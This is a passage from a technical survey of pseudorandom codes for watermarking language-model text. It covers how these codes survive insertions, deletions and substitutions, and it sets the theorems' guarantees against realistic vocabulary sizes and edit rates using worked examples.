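- The code survives edits to a fraction 1 − α/8 + 3p/α of its symbols.

The resulting watermark is undetectable and sound. Its detector recognises a stretch of ℓ tokens after edits to at most a fraction p of them, if the stretch has empirical entropy of at least (8n + 6αℓ) · ln |V|.

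The term α/8 is the share of codeword symbols that the sampler preserves in a text with enough entropy. The term 3p/α allows for an editor who concentrates changes in the unpredictable passages. If a text has 100 codewords but only ten of them lie in such passages, editing 1 per cent of the whole text can change 10 per cent of the text in those ten.

Combining this with the substitution code based on local weak pseudorandom functions gives the first undetectable watermark proven to survive a constant fraction of arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions. The proof does not require the text to be "variable", because the indexing code treats sampling errors as additional substitutions, wherever they occur.

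### What the theorem asks of a vocabulary

For |Σ| = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the first condition requires a vocabulary of 16,000⁴, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Real vocabularies have perhaps 100,000. And α = 0.5 is already too large to be useful, because the theorem requires a long stretch of text to have entropy above 6α times the maximum of ln |V| per token, which is possible only if α is below about 1/6.

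Since no code survives the replacement of all its symbols, the second condition also requires 3p/α < α/8. The edit rate p must therefore be below α²/24.

| α | Entropy needed, as a share of the maximum | Smallest vocabulary for 1,000 code symbols | Upper limit on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300% (impossible) | 6.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1% |
| 1/6 | 100% | 1.5 × 10⁵⁶ | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 10⁹⁸ | 0.04% |
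| 0.01 | 6% | 10¹¹⁸¹ | 0.0004% |

The last row is the closest to ordinary text. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the maximum is 16.6 bits per token, so one bit per token is about 6 per cent of the maximum. The "constant fraction" of edits is then about one in 240,000, whereas Golowich and Moitra motivate their work with an editor who replaces 5 per cent of the words.

A sharper proof could improve these constants, but if entropy is spread evenly over the text, each token would still need about log₂|Σ| bits of entropy for reliable steering. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols and 6 per cent of the maximum entropy, this alone requires a vocabulary of about 10⁵⁰ tokens.

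Golowich and Moitra acknowledge that the large alphabet may be a limitation. Among other replies, they point out that existing vocabularies already contain thousands of tokens and that future ones may be larger. Given the numbers in the table, these two points do little to resolve the limitation.

They also suggest grouping consecutive tokens into "mega-tokens". Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 form one of 10²⁵ groups. But grouping raises the maximum entropy along with the actual entropy, so a text with 6 per cent of the maximum entropy stays at 6 per cent. The last row of the table would require groups of about 240 tokens. The sampler would also have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible groups.

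Grouping also brings back the loss of synchronisation. If the detector forms groups by counting tokens, one inserted word shifts every later group boundary and changes every later mega-token. The indexing code tolerates reordered symbols, but most of the surviving text must still form the same symbols as before.

Golowich and Moitra's last proposal is *concatenation*, a standard method in coding theory. The indexing code would serve as the outer code, and an inner code would write each of its symbols as a short string over a small alphabet. For an outer alphabet of 1,024 symbols, the inner code could use all ten-bit strings. These would look random but have no redundancy, so a single deletion would disturb every later string. Using only some of a set of longer strings would add redundancy, but it would bring back the detectable pattern of codes built from a few permitted pieces. Golowich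 and Moitra leave finding a suitable inner code as an important direction for future work. Christ, Golowich and colleagues later built a binary code for edits based on a different assumption.

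## A binary code that survives a constant fraction of edits

Christ, Golowich and colleagues published their binary code for edits in December 2025, and it later appeared at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. They write large symbols as plain bits with no redundancy, rather than looking for an inner code with hidden redundancy. The decoder lists everything a damaged string could originally have been, without trying to repair it, and an outer code finds the right codeword among many wrong candidates.

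The result is the first binary pseudorandom code proved to survive a constant fraction of arbitrary edits. It is a secret-key code. Christ, Golowich and colleagues present it in zero-bit form but say it extends to messages.

### Codewords from polynomials

The outer code is a *Reed–Solomon code*, a classical code whose codewords are the values of a polynomial. Its symbols belong to a finite field F_q, a set of q symbols with addition, multiplication and division. If q is prime, this is simply arithmetic modulo q. For a polynomial p of degree at most k and n fixed points x₁, …, xₙ, the codeword is

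(p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)).

With arithmetic modulo 7, the polynomial 2x + 3 and the points 1 to 6 give the codeword 5 0 2 4 6 1.

Two different polynomials of degree at most k agree at no more than k points. With n = 100,000 and k = 10, two different codewords therefore have the same symbol in at most 10 of 100,000 positions. This large separation lets the decoder work with very poor information.

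Any k + 1 symbols of a random codeword are independent and uniformly random, because exactly one polynomial of degree at most k passes through any k + 1 chosen values. The shortest linear equations that all codewords satisfy involve k + 2 positions, a number called the code's *dual distance*. Christ, Golowich and colleagues set k = n^(1/5), so trying every set of k + 2 positions would take far longer than the quasipolynomial time in which the same attack breaks the sparse-check code.

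A plain Reed–Solomon codeword is still easy to recognise, so the code needs scrambling. Anyone can compute the polynomial from the first k + 1 symbols and check whether it matches the rest.

### The permuted codes conjecture

The scrambling uses a secret permutation σ of the n positions and, for each position i, a secret permutation πᵢ of the q symbols. These stay the same for all codewords. To produce a scrambled string from a code C:

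1. Draw a random codeword c from C.
2. Form the string ĉ with ĉᵢ = πᵢ(c_σ(i)).
3. Replace each symbol of ĉ, independently and with probability η, by a uniformly random symbol.

For example, if σ(1) = 4 and π₁ maps 4 to 0, a codeword with a 4 in its fourth position gives a scrambled string that begins with 0, unless the noise changes that symbol.

*Permuted codes conjecture.* Let C be any family of linear codes over F_q whose dual distance is at least n^c for some constant c > 0, and let η be any constant strictly between 0 and 1. Then no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing polynomially many strings produced in this way from the same number of uniformly random strings.

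The code for edits needs this conjecture only for Reed–Solomon codes with k = n^(1/5). Christ, Golowich and colleagues think it plausible that even algorithms running for 2^(n^c) steps, for some small constant c, would fail. The conjecture is new, but it follows from an older one about "permuted puzzles" that cryptographers had used for private database searches.

### Writing a codeword as numbered pairs

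Like the indexing code, this code makes each piece of the string name its own position. The difference is that each piece also carries a value, and that both are written in binary. The encoder works as follows:

1. It draws a random polynomial of degree at most k and computes its n values.
2. It replaces each value by a random symbol with probability 1/32, then adds a secret mask, which has one fixed random symbol for each position.
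3. It draws m = 4n^(4/5) positions at random, allowing repeats.
4. For each drawn position i, it takes the masked value at position σ(i), applies πᵢ, and writes i and the result next to each other in binary.

When a position comes up a second time, the encoder writes a random symbol after it. Otherwise the same position would always be followed by the same symbol. With n = 100,000 and m = 40,000, an observer would see about 8,000 such repeats in a single codeword and almost none in a random string.

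If the scrambled strings were uniformly random, the resulting pairs would be too. The permuted codes conjecture therefore implies that codewords look random.

For n = 100,000, a position and a symbol take about 17 bits each, so a pair takes about 34 bits and the whole codeword of 40,000 pairs takes about 1.36 million. The construction uses powers of two for n and q so that every bit string is a valid pair, but this example uses round numbers. About 33,000 of the pairs contain a position that no earlier pair contains, and the encoder's noise corrupts about 1,000 of those, leaving about 32,000 correct pairs.

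### Reading every stretch in every possible way

The decoder does not know where a pair begins after edits, so it tries every starting point:

1. It takes each stretch of 34 consecutive bits in the received string.
2. It lists all pairs (i, z) whose binary form lies within a set edit distance of that stretch.
3. For each of these pairs, it undoes πᵢ, subtracts the mask, and adds the result to a list of candidates for position σ(i).
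4. It shortens any list that exceeds a fixed limit.
5. It searches for a polynomial that fits enough of the lists, and reports a codeword if it finds one.

Suppose pairs have only six bits, three for the position and three for the symbol, and the encoder writes (5, 3), (2, 6) and (7, 1):

101011 010110 111001

An editor deletes the third bit, which leaves 10011010110111001. A decoder that cut this into blocks of six would get every pair wrong. However, the six-bit stretches that start at the sixth and twelfth bits are 010110 and 111001, so the second and third pairs are intact. The first stretch is 100110. Deleting its last bit and inserting a 1 after its second bit restores 101011, so the first pair is among the 22 strings that one deletion and one insertion can produce from this stretch. The other 21 are wrong candidates, as are nearly all the candidates from stretches that straddle two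 pairs.

The secret mask and permutation, which made a single deletion so damaging to the sparse-check code, are not a problem here. Each pair includes the position it belongs to, so the decoder knows which mask symbol and which permutation to undo however far the pair has moved.

### List recovery

In *list recovery*, the decoder gets a list of candidate symbols for each position, rather than the single, possibly wrong symbol it gets in ordinary decoding. A code of length n is (ζ, ℓ)-list recoverable if an efficient algorithm, given n lists of at most ℓ symbols each, can find every codeword whose symbol is on the list in at least ζn positions. The lists at the other positions may be empty or contain only wrong symbols.

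Here are six lists for the small code modulo 7, with polynomials of degree at most 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1, 5 | 0, 4 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 0, 4 | none |
| Value of 2x + 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The polynomial 2x + 3 fits four lists, and each of the other 48 polynomials fits at most three. The decoder can therefore identify it even though at least half of the candidates in each list are wrong and two lists don't contain the correct candidate.

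Trying every polynomial is impossible for a code of useful size, but Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan published an efficient method for Reed–Solomon codes in 1998. It works whenever

ζn ≥ √(kℓn).

For n = 100,000, k = 10 and ℓ = 100, the right-hand side is √(10 · 100 · 100,000) = 10,000, so ζ = 0.1. The decoder can find the codeword if the right symbol appears on one list in ten, even when each of those lists also contains 99 wrong symbols. An undamaged codeword supplies about 32,000 correct pairs, more than three times the number the decoder needs.

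An unrelated text almost never reaches this threshold. The secret mask ensures that, for any fixed text, a list of 100 symbols contains a particular one of the 100,000 possible symbols with probability 1/1,000. A given codeword therefore fits about 100 lists by chance, far below the threshold of 10,000. Even with about 10⁵⁵ codewords, the chance that any of them fits 10,000 lists is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰.

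### Why enough pairs survive

If an editor can make at most e edits per pair on average, fewer than 1/16 of the pairs can receive more than 16e edits, because otherwise the total would exceed the limit. For each of the other pairs, however the editor distributes the edits, some stretch of the received string is within 32e edits of the original pair. The bound is 32e rather than 16e because the decoder's stretches all have the same length, while edits may have lengthened or shortened the pair.

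The decoder must search far enough to find these pairs without filling its lists with wrong candidates. Both are possible because a pair has only about 2 log₂ n bits. Suppose the decoder allows edits amounting to a fraction ε of those bits. The number of strings it has to consider for each stretch is then at most

n^(2 · log₂(6e) · ε · log₂(1/ε)),

where e now stands for the number 2.718…. For ε = 0.003 this is about n^0.2, so the lists can stay much shorter than n. If the pairs were much longer than log n, the number of nearby strings would grow faster than any polynomial.

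At n = 100,000 the decoder works best when it accepts only exact matches. Each of the 1.36 million stretches then adds one candidate, which gives about 14 per list. An editor limited to one edit per 400 bits can make 3,400 edits, and each spoils at most one pair, so at least 28,500 correct pairs remain. To leave fewer than 10,000 correct pairs, the editor would have to change about 1.6 per cent of the bits.

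At an edit rate of 5 per cent, however, the editor could damage every pair. Allowing one deletion and one insertion per stretch would not help at this size. Each stretch would then produce about 560 candidates and each list would have about 7,600, so the condition above would require 87,000 matches, but a codeword has only 32,000. The wider search becomes feasible with longer codes, because the number of nearby strings grows much more slowly than n. It also becomes necessary, because the pairs get longer too, and once they are long enough, an editor can damage all of them at any constant edit rate.

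Christ, Golowich and colleagues state their theorem for edit rates up to 1/400, where a substitution counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. This limit looks too high, because their proof requires the exponent log₂(6e) · ε · log₂(1/ε) to be at most 0.1, where ε is 32 times the edit rate. At a rate of 1/400 the exponent is about 1.2, and it falls to 0.1 only at about one edit per 11,000 bits. The conclusion that the code tolerates some constant rate does not depend on the exact figure. The proof's other inequalities hold only once n exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁴, so this theorem, like the earlier ones, applies to very long codes.

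### When sampling has already damaged the bits

A text watermark has to survive errors from the sampler as well as from an editor, and the sampler makes far more of them. At p = 0.3, the sampler gets 20 per cent of the bits wrong, or about seven in a 34-bit pair. About 7 million strings lie within seven substitutions of each stretch. If the decoder listed all of them for each of its 1.36 million stretches, each of the 17 billion possible pairs would appear more than 500 times, and the lists would contain no information.

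Longer codes do not solve this problem. If a fraction η of the bits are wrong, a pair of 2 log₂ n bits has about n^(2h(η)) possible originals, where

h(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

There are only about n symbols, so the lists are useful only if 2h(η) is below 1, which requires η below 11 per cent. But low-entropy text pushes the error rate close to 50 per cent.

Half of the bits in each pair encode a position. The decoder needs these bits to tell where a symbol belongs after an edit, but they enlarge the search without increasing the number of possible symbols, which limits how long a useful list can be.

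Christ, Golowich and colleagues therefore let several symbols share one position number. They replace the Reed–Solomon code with a *folded Reed–Solomon code*, which groups s consecutive values of the polynomial into a single large symbol. The points are successive powers of a fixed element γ whose powers run through all nonzero elements of the field. Modulo 7, one such element is 3, with powers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. At these points the polynomial 2x + 3 has the values 5, 2, 0, 1, 4, 6. Folding with s = 2 turns them into three symbols:

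(5, 2) (0, 1) (4, 6)

The encoder writes one position number before each group. A numbered group has about (s + 1) log₂ n bits, of which only a fraction 1/(s + 1) encodes the position. There are now about n^s possible groups for each position, so the lists can be much longer and still be useful. The same count as before gives the condition h(η) < s/(s + 1).

| Symbols per position number | Bits spent on the position | Upper limit on wrong bits |
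|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11% |
| 4 | 20% | 24% |
| 9 | 10% | 32% |
| 99 | 1% | 44% |

These limits apply to very long codes with evenly spread errors and no editing. If p = 0.05 throughout a text, the sampler gets 45 per cent of the bits wrong, and the text would need about 140 symbols per position number.

Folded codes also have a stronger list-recovery algorithm, due to Guruswami and Atri Rudra. For N groups, it works if

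ζN ≥ k · (Nℓ)^(1/(s+1)) + 2.

With N = 100,000, k = 10 and s = 9, the decoder again needs matches in only a tenth of the positions, but each list may now contain 10²⁵ candidates, too many for any computer to store. The running time, N^O(s), is polynomial in N for any fixed s, but the exponent grows with the number of symbols in a group.

A folded code is linear over individual field elements, but not when each group of elements counts as one symbol, so the permuted codes conjecture does not cover it. Christ, Golowich and colleagues add a separate conjecture that scrambled folded codewords also look random, with permutations that act on whole groups.

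### The watermark theorem

The watermark combines the folded code with Christ and Gunn's sampling rule. For every constant α > 0, the theorem gives an undetectable and sound watermark that tolerates edits to a fraction of the text on the order of α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their summary, Christ, Golowich and colleagues describe α as the entropy required per token. Theirs was the first undetectable watermark proved to survive a constant fraction of edits when the entropy per token is only a constant.

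The seventh power comes from three losses. For text with entropy α, the sampler's error rate is only about α² below one half. When the error rate is p below one half, the folded code tolerates edits at a rate of about p³, which is α⁶ here. An editor may also concentrate on the passages with enough entropy to carry the watermark, which multiplies the tolerable rate by another factor of α.

At α = 0.5, α⁷ is 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. The theorem does not give the constant in front of α⁷, so the actual tolerance could be much lower. The formal version, which treats a model that writes one bit at a time, also requires more entropy than the summary suggests. It guarantees detection only on a long stretch with more than 8α bits of entropy per binary symbol. The guarantee therefore cannot apply at α = 0.5, because each symbol would need more than four bits of entropy and can carry at most one.

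| α | Entropy needed per binary symbol | α⁷ | Symbols per position number in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 bits (impossible) | 1 in 128 | 128 |
| 1/8 | 1 bit | 1 in 2.1 million | 32,768 |
| 1/16 | 0.5 bits | 1 in 268 million | 524,288 |
| 1/80 | 0.1 bits | 1 in 21 trillion | 328 million |

Even these rates overstate what the proof guarantees. For α = 1/16, its inequalities allow at most about one edit in four trillion bits. The last column is 8/α⁴, which appears in the exponent of the detector's running time. Christ, Golowich and colleagues list both the seventh power and the slow detector as problems for further work.

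Ordinary text has about 0.06 bits of entropy per binary symbol, which is below the last row of the table. Mazor and colleagues accordingly list this watermark among those whose required entropy per token grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their own scheme avoids this requirement.

The advance over Golowich and Moitra's watermark is therefore theoretical, since neither theorem's guarantee comes close to covering an editor who replaces one word in twenty.

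### An editor who holds the key

Apart from the sampler's errors, the robustness argument makes no assumption about what the editor knows. The bound on badly damaged pairs holds for any choice of edits, and list recovery succeeds whenever enough correct candidates remain. Christ, Golowich and colleagues therefore prove that, for every key and almost every codeword, the decoder recognises every string within the permitted number of edits of that codeword. For such a codeword, even an editor with the key and unlimited computing time cannot find edits within the limit that prevent detection.

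The sparse-check code fails against this editor because its decoder relies on a very slight excess of satisfied checks. Someone who knows the checks can remove that excess with few changes by targeting the bits that appear in many of them. In the new code, every correct pair counts equally.

In the example with n = 100,000 and exact matches, knowing the key helps an editor only slightly. Any reader can see which pairs repeat an earlier position and can leave those alone. The key also reveals the roughly 1,000 pairs that the encoder's noise has already spoilt. Avoiding these saves the editor about 3 per cent of the 22,000 or more edits needed to hide the codeword.

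Publishing the detection key would therefore make the watermark hardly any easier to remove. But anyone with the key could recognise every watermarked text and, because the key contains everything required for encoding, add the watermark to their own text. A positive result would then be weak evidence of where a text came from.

To prevent such forgeries, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) combines hidden messages with digital signatures, which only the holder of a signing key can produce. Its secret-key version can use ideal pseudorandom codes to carry the hidden messages. The guarantee then covers substitutions to somewhat less than a quarter of the symbols, but not insertions or deletions.

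### Why the encoder has to stay secret

This code cannot be made public-key by publishing its key, because the encoder uses σ and the permutations πᵢ directly, and anyone who has these can undo the scrambling. Huang and colleagues point out that a public-key version would have to include the permutations in the public key, and the permuted codes conjecture does not cover an observer who knows them.

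Christ and Gunn's code avoids this problem because it is linear. Anyone can combine columns of its public matrix into new codewords without learning the secret checks. Scrambled Reed–Solomon codewords cannot be combined this way. Each position has its own random permutation of a large alphabet, so the sum of two scrambled codewords is no longer one itself.

With a binary alphabet, permuting the two symbols at a position either swaps 0 and 1 or does nothing, so it acts as a mask and leaves the linear structure usable. Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi (2026), in *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions*, tried to use this with *Raw Reed–Solomon codes*, binary codes obtained by writing the symbols of certain Reed–Solomon codewords as bits. They found that publishing a permuted generator matrix fails, because an efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a random one.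 Multiplying the matrix by a sparse invertible matrix hides the structure, as far as they can tell. The resulting public-key code survives substitutions to almost one sixth of the bits, but its guarantee does not cover insertions or deletions.

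## Public-key codes for smaller numbers of edits

In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published the first public-key binary code proved to survive arbitrary patterns of insertions and deletions. It tolerates about n^(1−c) edits in a codeword of n bits, for some constant c above 0. The secret-key code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues tolerates more edits, up to a constant fraction of n, but the public-key code needs no assumptions beyond those behind public-key codes for substitutions.

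Public encoding would help a provider whose model runs on many machines, some perhaps run by other companies. With a secret-key code, every machine that writes watermarked text holds a key that can also detect the watermark, so a single leak lets an outsider identify watermarked text. A leaked public key would let the outsider add the watermark but not detect it.

The code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues cannot work this way, because its encoder needs permutations that must stay secret. Huang and colleagues start from a public-key code for substitutions and convert its codewords into strings that tolerate edits.

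### A walk that recovers from a shift

The conversion uses the *CGK embedding* from *Streaming algorithms for embedding and computing edit distance* (Chakraborty, Goldenberg and Koucký, 2015). It was designed to turn edit distance into Hamming distance, which is easier to compute. The embedding reads a string from left to right. At each step it copies the current bit to the output, then either stays on that bit or advances to the next. A random list, shared by everyone who uses the embedding, contains two instructions for each step, one to follow if the current bit is 0 and one if it is 1.

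Deleting the first bit of 110100 and appending a 1 gives 101001, which differs from the original in four of six positions. The table shows the same walk on both strings.

| Step | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Output for 110100 | Output for 101001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advance | advance | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | stay | advance | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | stay | stay | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | advance | stay | 0 | 0 |
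| 5 | stay | advance | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | stay | stay | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | advance | advance | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | stay | advance | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | advance | stay | 0 | 0 |

The outputs differ only at step 2, where the walk on the first string reads a 1 and advances, while the walk on the second reads a 0 and stays. This makes up for the missing bit. From then on both walks read the same bits, follow the same instructions and remain aligned, although each is computed without access to the other string.

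### Why k edits become about k² substitutions

The two walks can take longer to realign. While they read equal bits, they move together, so the gap between their positions stays the same. When they read different bits, their instructions are independent coin flips, so the gap grows by one with probability 1/4, shrinks by one with probability 1/4, and otherwise does not change. After a single deletion, the gap has to change by one in the right direction for the walks to realign.

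This takes at most four differing bits about half the time. But in 11 per cent of cases it takes more than 100, and in 1 per cent more than 10,000, because the gap can first drift a long way in the wrong direction.

A random walk needs on the order of k² steps to cover a distance of k. Ten scattered deletions require ten walks over a distance of one, which together are equivalent to one walk over a distance of ten. The median number of differing bits is about 440, far more than ten times the median for one deletion, because at least one of the ten walks is often very long.

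Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, for any constant c, strings at edit distance k have outputs that differ in at most ck² positions with probability at least 1 − 12/√c. For a probability of two thirds, this requires c = 1,296, though the random-walk calculation gives only about 11. The k² growth is unavoidable for some patterns of edits. Flipping k evenly spaced bits of a long random string typically changes about k² positions of the output, whereas flipping the first k bits changes only about k. *EmbedJoin* (2017), which uses the embedding to find similar strings in large datasets, reports much better results in practice than the worst case, but a code that has to survive every pattern of edits cannot rely on this.

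### Running the walk backwards

Huang and colleagues use the embedding in the decoder and its reverse in the encoder. For a block of n bits, the procedure is as follows:

1. The encoder produces a hidden codeword of 1.5n bits with a code for substitutions and XORs it with a random mask.
2. It follows the walk through an empty block. When the walk reaches a new position, the encoder writes the current hidden bit there.
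3. When the walk stays on a position, the next hidden bit ought to equal the bit already written. If it does not, the encoder ignores it, which amounts to flipping that hidden bit.
4. The encoder fills any positions that the walk never reached with fresh random bits.
5. The decoder runs the walk forwards on the received block, removes the mask and passes the result to the substitution decoder.

Suppose the masked hidden codeword is 101011000 and the walk follows the instructions in the table. The encoder writes 10110, then adds a random sixth bit. Running the walk forwards on this block gives

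100011100

which differs from the hidden codeword in the third and seventh positions. These are the two places where the walk had stayed and the next hidden bit did not match.

In a long block, about a quarter of the hidden bits need such a repair, because the walk stays in place half the time and a random bit then disagrees half the time. Huang and colleagues state this bound for every hidden string, but it fails for 010101…, where about a third of the bits would need repair. This doesn't affect their theorem, because the mask makes the hidden string random.

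The substitution code must therefore tolerate more than 25 per cent wrong bits before anyone edits the text. The public-key code of Dyseryn and colleagues tolerates less than one sixth, but Christ and Gunn's code works at any error rate below one half. At an error rate of 25 per cent, with parity checks on ten positions each, it needs about 67 million checks for a margin of four standard deviations, and so a block of about 45 million bits.

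The written block looks random because every bit in it is either fresh or a copy of a hidden bit that the encoder has not written before. In the example, the first five bits come from positions 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 of the hidden codeword. The walk and the earlier bits alone determine which hidden bit comes next, so if the hidden bits are coin flips, the written bits are too. This holds even for an observer who knows the walk and the mask, so both can be part of the public key. Blocks made from real codewords are then as hard to recognise as the codewords themselves.

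### Many blocks and a sliding window

A single block is not reliable enough because the two walks sometimes stay apart for a long time, so the full codeword consists of many blocks, each with its own keys, walk and mask. At least half of the blocks receive no more than twice the average number of edits. If each of these decodes with probability one half, the probability that all blocks in a 40-block codeword fail is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

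Edits also move the boundaries between blocks, so the decoder tries every stretch of the received string with the keys of every block. It reports a codeword as soon as one attempt succeeds. For a million bits and 40 blocks, the search could take up to 20 trillion attempts. This number grows only polynomially with the length, and each attempt has a negligible chance of a false alarm.

A block of n bits can tolerate a number of wrong hidden bits proportional to n. Since k edits cause about k² wrong hidden bits, k can be at most proportional to √n, a rate of one edit in every √n bits. Adding more blocks of the same length raises the total number of edits the code can tolerate, but not the rate.

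For a whole codeword of N bits to survive N^(1−c) edits, or one edit in every N^c bits, the blocks must have about N^(2c) bits each. Surviving edits to a constant fraction of the bits would require c = 0, but then the blocks would have constant length and an observer could break them by brute force.

| Codeword length | Edits for c = 1/2 | Edits for c = 1/4 | Edits at a constant 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
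| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 million | 5 million |

For c = 1/2, the code tolerates 1,000 edits in a million symbols, or 0.1 per cent, but only 10,000 in 100 million, or 0.01 per cent. These figures leave out a constant factor. The inequalities in Huang and colleagues' proof limit this factor to about 0.013, which reduces 1,000 edits to 13.

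The theorem also assumes an oblivious channel, whose errors depend on neither the keys nor the codeword. The bound on k² holds only if the strings are independent of the walk. The mask makes the original block independent of it, and the oblivious channel keeps the edited block independent too. An editor who reads the walks in the public key could look for edits that keep the two walks apart.

### Reaching the same range without the embedding

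When edits are this rare, a simpler code also works. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) describes a secret-key code by Ghentiyala and Guruswami for rare bit flips. The code has many short blocks, each containing a random string followed by a keyed pseudorandom function of that string, and the decoder needs only one undamaged block.

The same idea works for insertions and deletions if the decoder slides a window over the text. A million bits hold 2,000 blocks of 500 bits, and 1,000 edits can damage at most half of them, even if the editor knows every key. If the blocks are short codewords of Christ and Gunn's public-key code, the encoding key can also be public. Their watermark detector already tries every start and end point.

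The embedding allows longer blocks, which are harder to break. If there is one edit in every d bits, blocks without the embedding must be shorter than d bits to guarantee that at least one has no edits, whereas the embedding allows a length proportional to d². With the constants in the proof, however, the embedding's blocks are longer only if d exceeds about 6,000.

The short blocks in Christ and Gunn's code also have an advantage for generated text. When the model writes a 1 with probability 0.3, the sampler gets 20 per cent of the codeword bits wrong. An otherwise unedited block tolerates these substitutions because they do not shift the other bits. Under Huang and colleagues' theorem, however, they count as edits, and in a long codeword they far exceed the limit of n^(1−c). Each substituted bit can push the two walks apart, just as a deletion can. The embedding therefore does not by itself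 provide a watermark for ordinary text.

### Adding a message

The second half of the paper shows how to turn zero-bit codes into codes that carry long messages. The conversion works for any zero-bit code that survives edits, whether or not it uses the embedding, provided that each codeword is uniformly random when the key is random too.

As in Christ and Gunn's code for long messages, the encoder draws a short random seed, protects it with zero-bit codewords and uses it to disguise the *payload*, the part that carries the message. Christ and Gunn scatter the bits of the protected seed with a random permutation, but after a deletion the decoder could no longer find them. Huang and colleagues keep each zero-bit codeword in one piece:

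1. The encoder applies an ordinary error-correcting code to the seed and appends as many 1s as the encoded seed has bits.
2. It represents each 1 in the result by a zero-bit codeword and each 0 by a random string of the same length. Each of these *marker blocks* has its own key.
3. It inserts the marker blocks at random places in the payload, without letting them overlap.
4. The decoder searches the whole received string for each marker block. It reads a 1 if it finds the codeword and a 0 if it does not, then corrects the errors and recovers the seed.

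An oblivious editor cannot target the marker blocks. If the editor replaces a single passage that makes up 5 per cent of the string, about 5 per cent of the blocks disappear, and the seed's error-correcting code can repair the loss. The appended 1s protect against false alarms. In an unrelated text the decoder finds no codewords and reads only 0s, which might be mistaken for an encoded seed if the 1s were not required.

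Once the decoder has the seed, it can treat the marker blocks as extra insertions in the payload. Their share of the total length tends to zero, so the rate of the whole code approaches that of the payload code. With realistic seed and block lengths, the two rates are close only when the message is very long. If the seed has 128 bits and its error-correcting code doubles the length, there are 512 marker blocks. At 45 million bits each, they take up 23 billion bits before the payload begins.

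### Labels generated from the seed

The payload needs its own protection against edits. A synchronisation string would help the decoder align it, but a fixed one would appear in every codeword and make the codewords distinguishable from random strings. The encoder and decoder can instead use the seed to generate a new string of labels for each codeword. Each payload symbol pairs a disguised message symbol with one of these labels. A pseudorandom generator produces the labels and the disguise from separate parts of the seed.

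After recovering the seed, the decoder regenerates the labels and uses them to realign the payload, as it would with a fixed synchronisation string. The proof uses about 26,000/δ⁴ different labels to keep the misalignment errors below a fraction δ of the length.

For δ = 0.1, this gives about 260 million labels, or 28 bits per symbol. For the labels to take up only a tenth of each symbol, the message part must be 252 bits, so the alphabet has 2²⁸⁰ symbols. Huang and colleagues call such an alphabet constant because its size does not grow with the codeword length, but a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 has at most about 17 bits of entropy, far too little to carry a 280-bit symbol.

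### Different codes for different blocks

A binary symbol is too small to hold a label, and visible markers between blocks would reveal the code. So Huang and colleagues adapt a 2023 code by Kuan Cheng and colleagues, which needs no markers because each short block uses a different inner code. If a deletion shifts the fifth block to where the fourth should be, its contents do not fit the fourth block's code. The decoder can therefore tell a block's position from the code it fits.

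The inner codes are random linear codes generated from the seed, and they change with every codeword, so an observer cannot collect a fixed set of permitted pieces. The decoder decodes each inner code by brute force, which is feasible only if the block length is proportional to log n. The probability that a random code this short fails to be distinctive shrinks only polynomially in n. The encoder therefore joins many such payloads with a further Reed–Solomon code, which can recover the message even if some of them fail. The inner codes' rate, just below one half, determines the rate of the whole code.

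| Alphabet | Rate | Edits survived | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Zero-bit | n^(1−c) | LPN, or LPN with planted XOR |
| Binary | Close to 1/2 | n^(1−c) | The same |
| Large but constant | Close to 1 | n^(1−c) | The same |
| Growing with the security parameter | 1 − ε | Almost a fraction ε | Local weak pseudorandom functions |

"LPN" in the first row means the subexponential version that Christ and Gunn also use. All four results are for oblivious channels.

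The code in the last row, by Huang and colleagues, comes arbitrarily close to the *Singleton bound* for small ε, counting a substitution as two edits. This bound is the best possible trade-off between rate and deletions. For example, a code of rate 0.9 cannot survive the loss of more than 10 per cent of its symbols, because the rest would be too few to hold the message. Huang and colleagues' code uses Golowich and Moitra's indexing code for the marker blocks, so it also has a large alphabet.

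It also relies on that code's assumption. Huang and colleagues state the result for public-key codes, but the code that Golowich and Moitra build from local weak pseudorandom functions is secret-key. A public-key version would need to be built on a public-key substitution code, such as Christ and Gunn's, and would rely on that code's assumptions.

The same method can raise the rate of the secret-key code from permuted puzzles, which Christ, Golowich and colleagues present in zero-bit form. The general theorem turns any suitable binary zero-bit code that survives a constant fraction of edits into a code of rate 1/2 − ε that also survives a constant fraction, at most on the order of ε³/log(1/ε). For ε = 0.1 and a base-2 logarithm, this is about 0.03 per cent, ignoring constant factors.

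### Towards a constant fraction

Huang and colleagues see two ways to build a public-key binary code that survives a constant fraction of edits. One is to convert edits to substitutions with a different method that has much less distortion than the CGK embedding, whose quadratic distortion they consider inherent. The other is to use a new hardness assumption that supports robustness to edits directly.

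*Advancing Pseudorandom Codes* (Chen, Mao and Yi, 2026) bases public-key codes on a new variant of LPN and decodes them by searching local windows instead of counting parity checks across the whole codeword. It also constructs a public-key code that stays secure when attackers can query the decoder before they receive the codeword they want to attack, and proves this without treating a hash function as perfectly random. Dehmel and Li prove an upper limit on the deletions a public-key code with several messages can survive when the editor uses the public key. Their September 2026 review of known codes lists no public-key binary code that survives a constant fraction of arbitrary edits.

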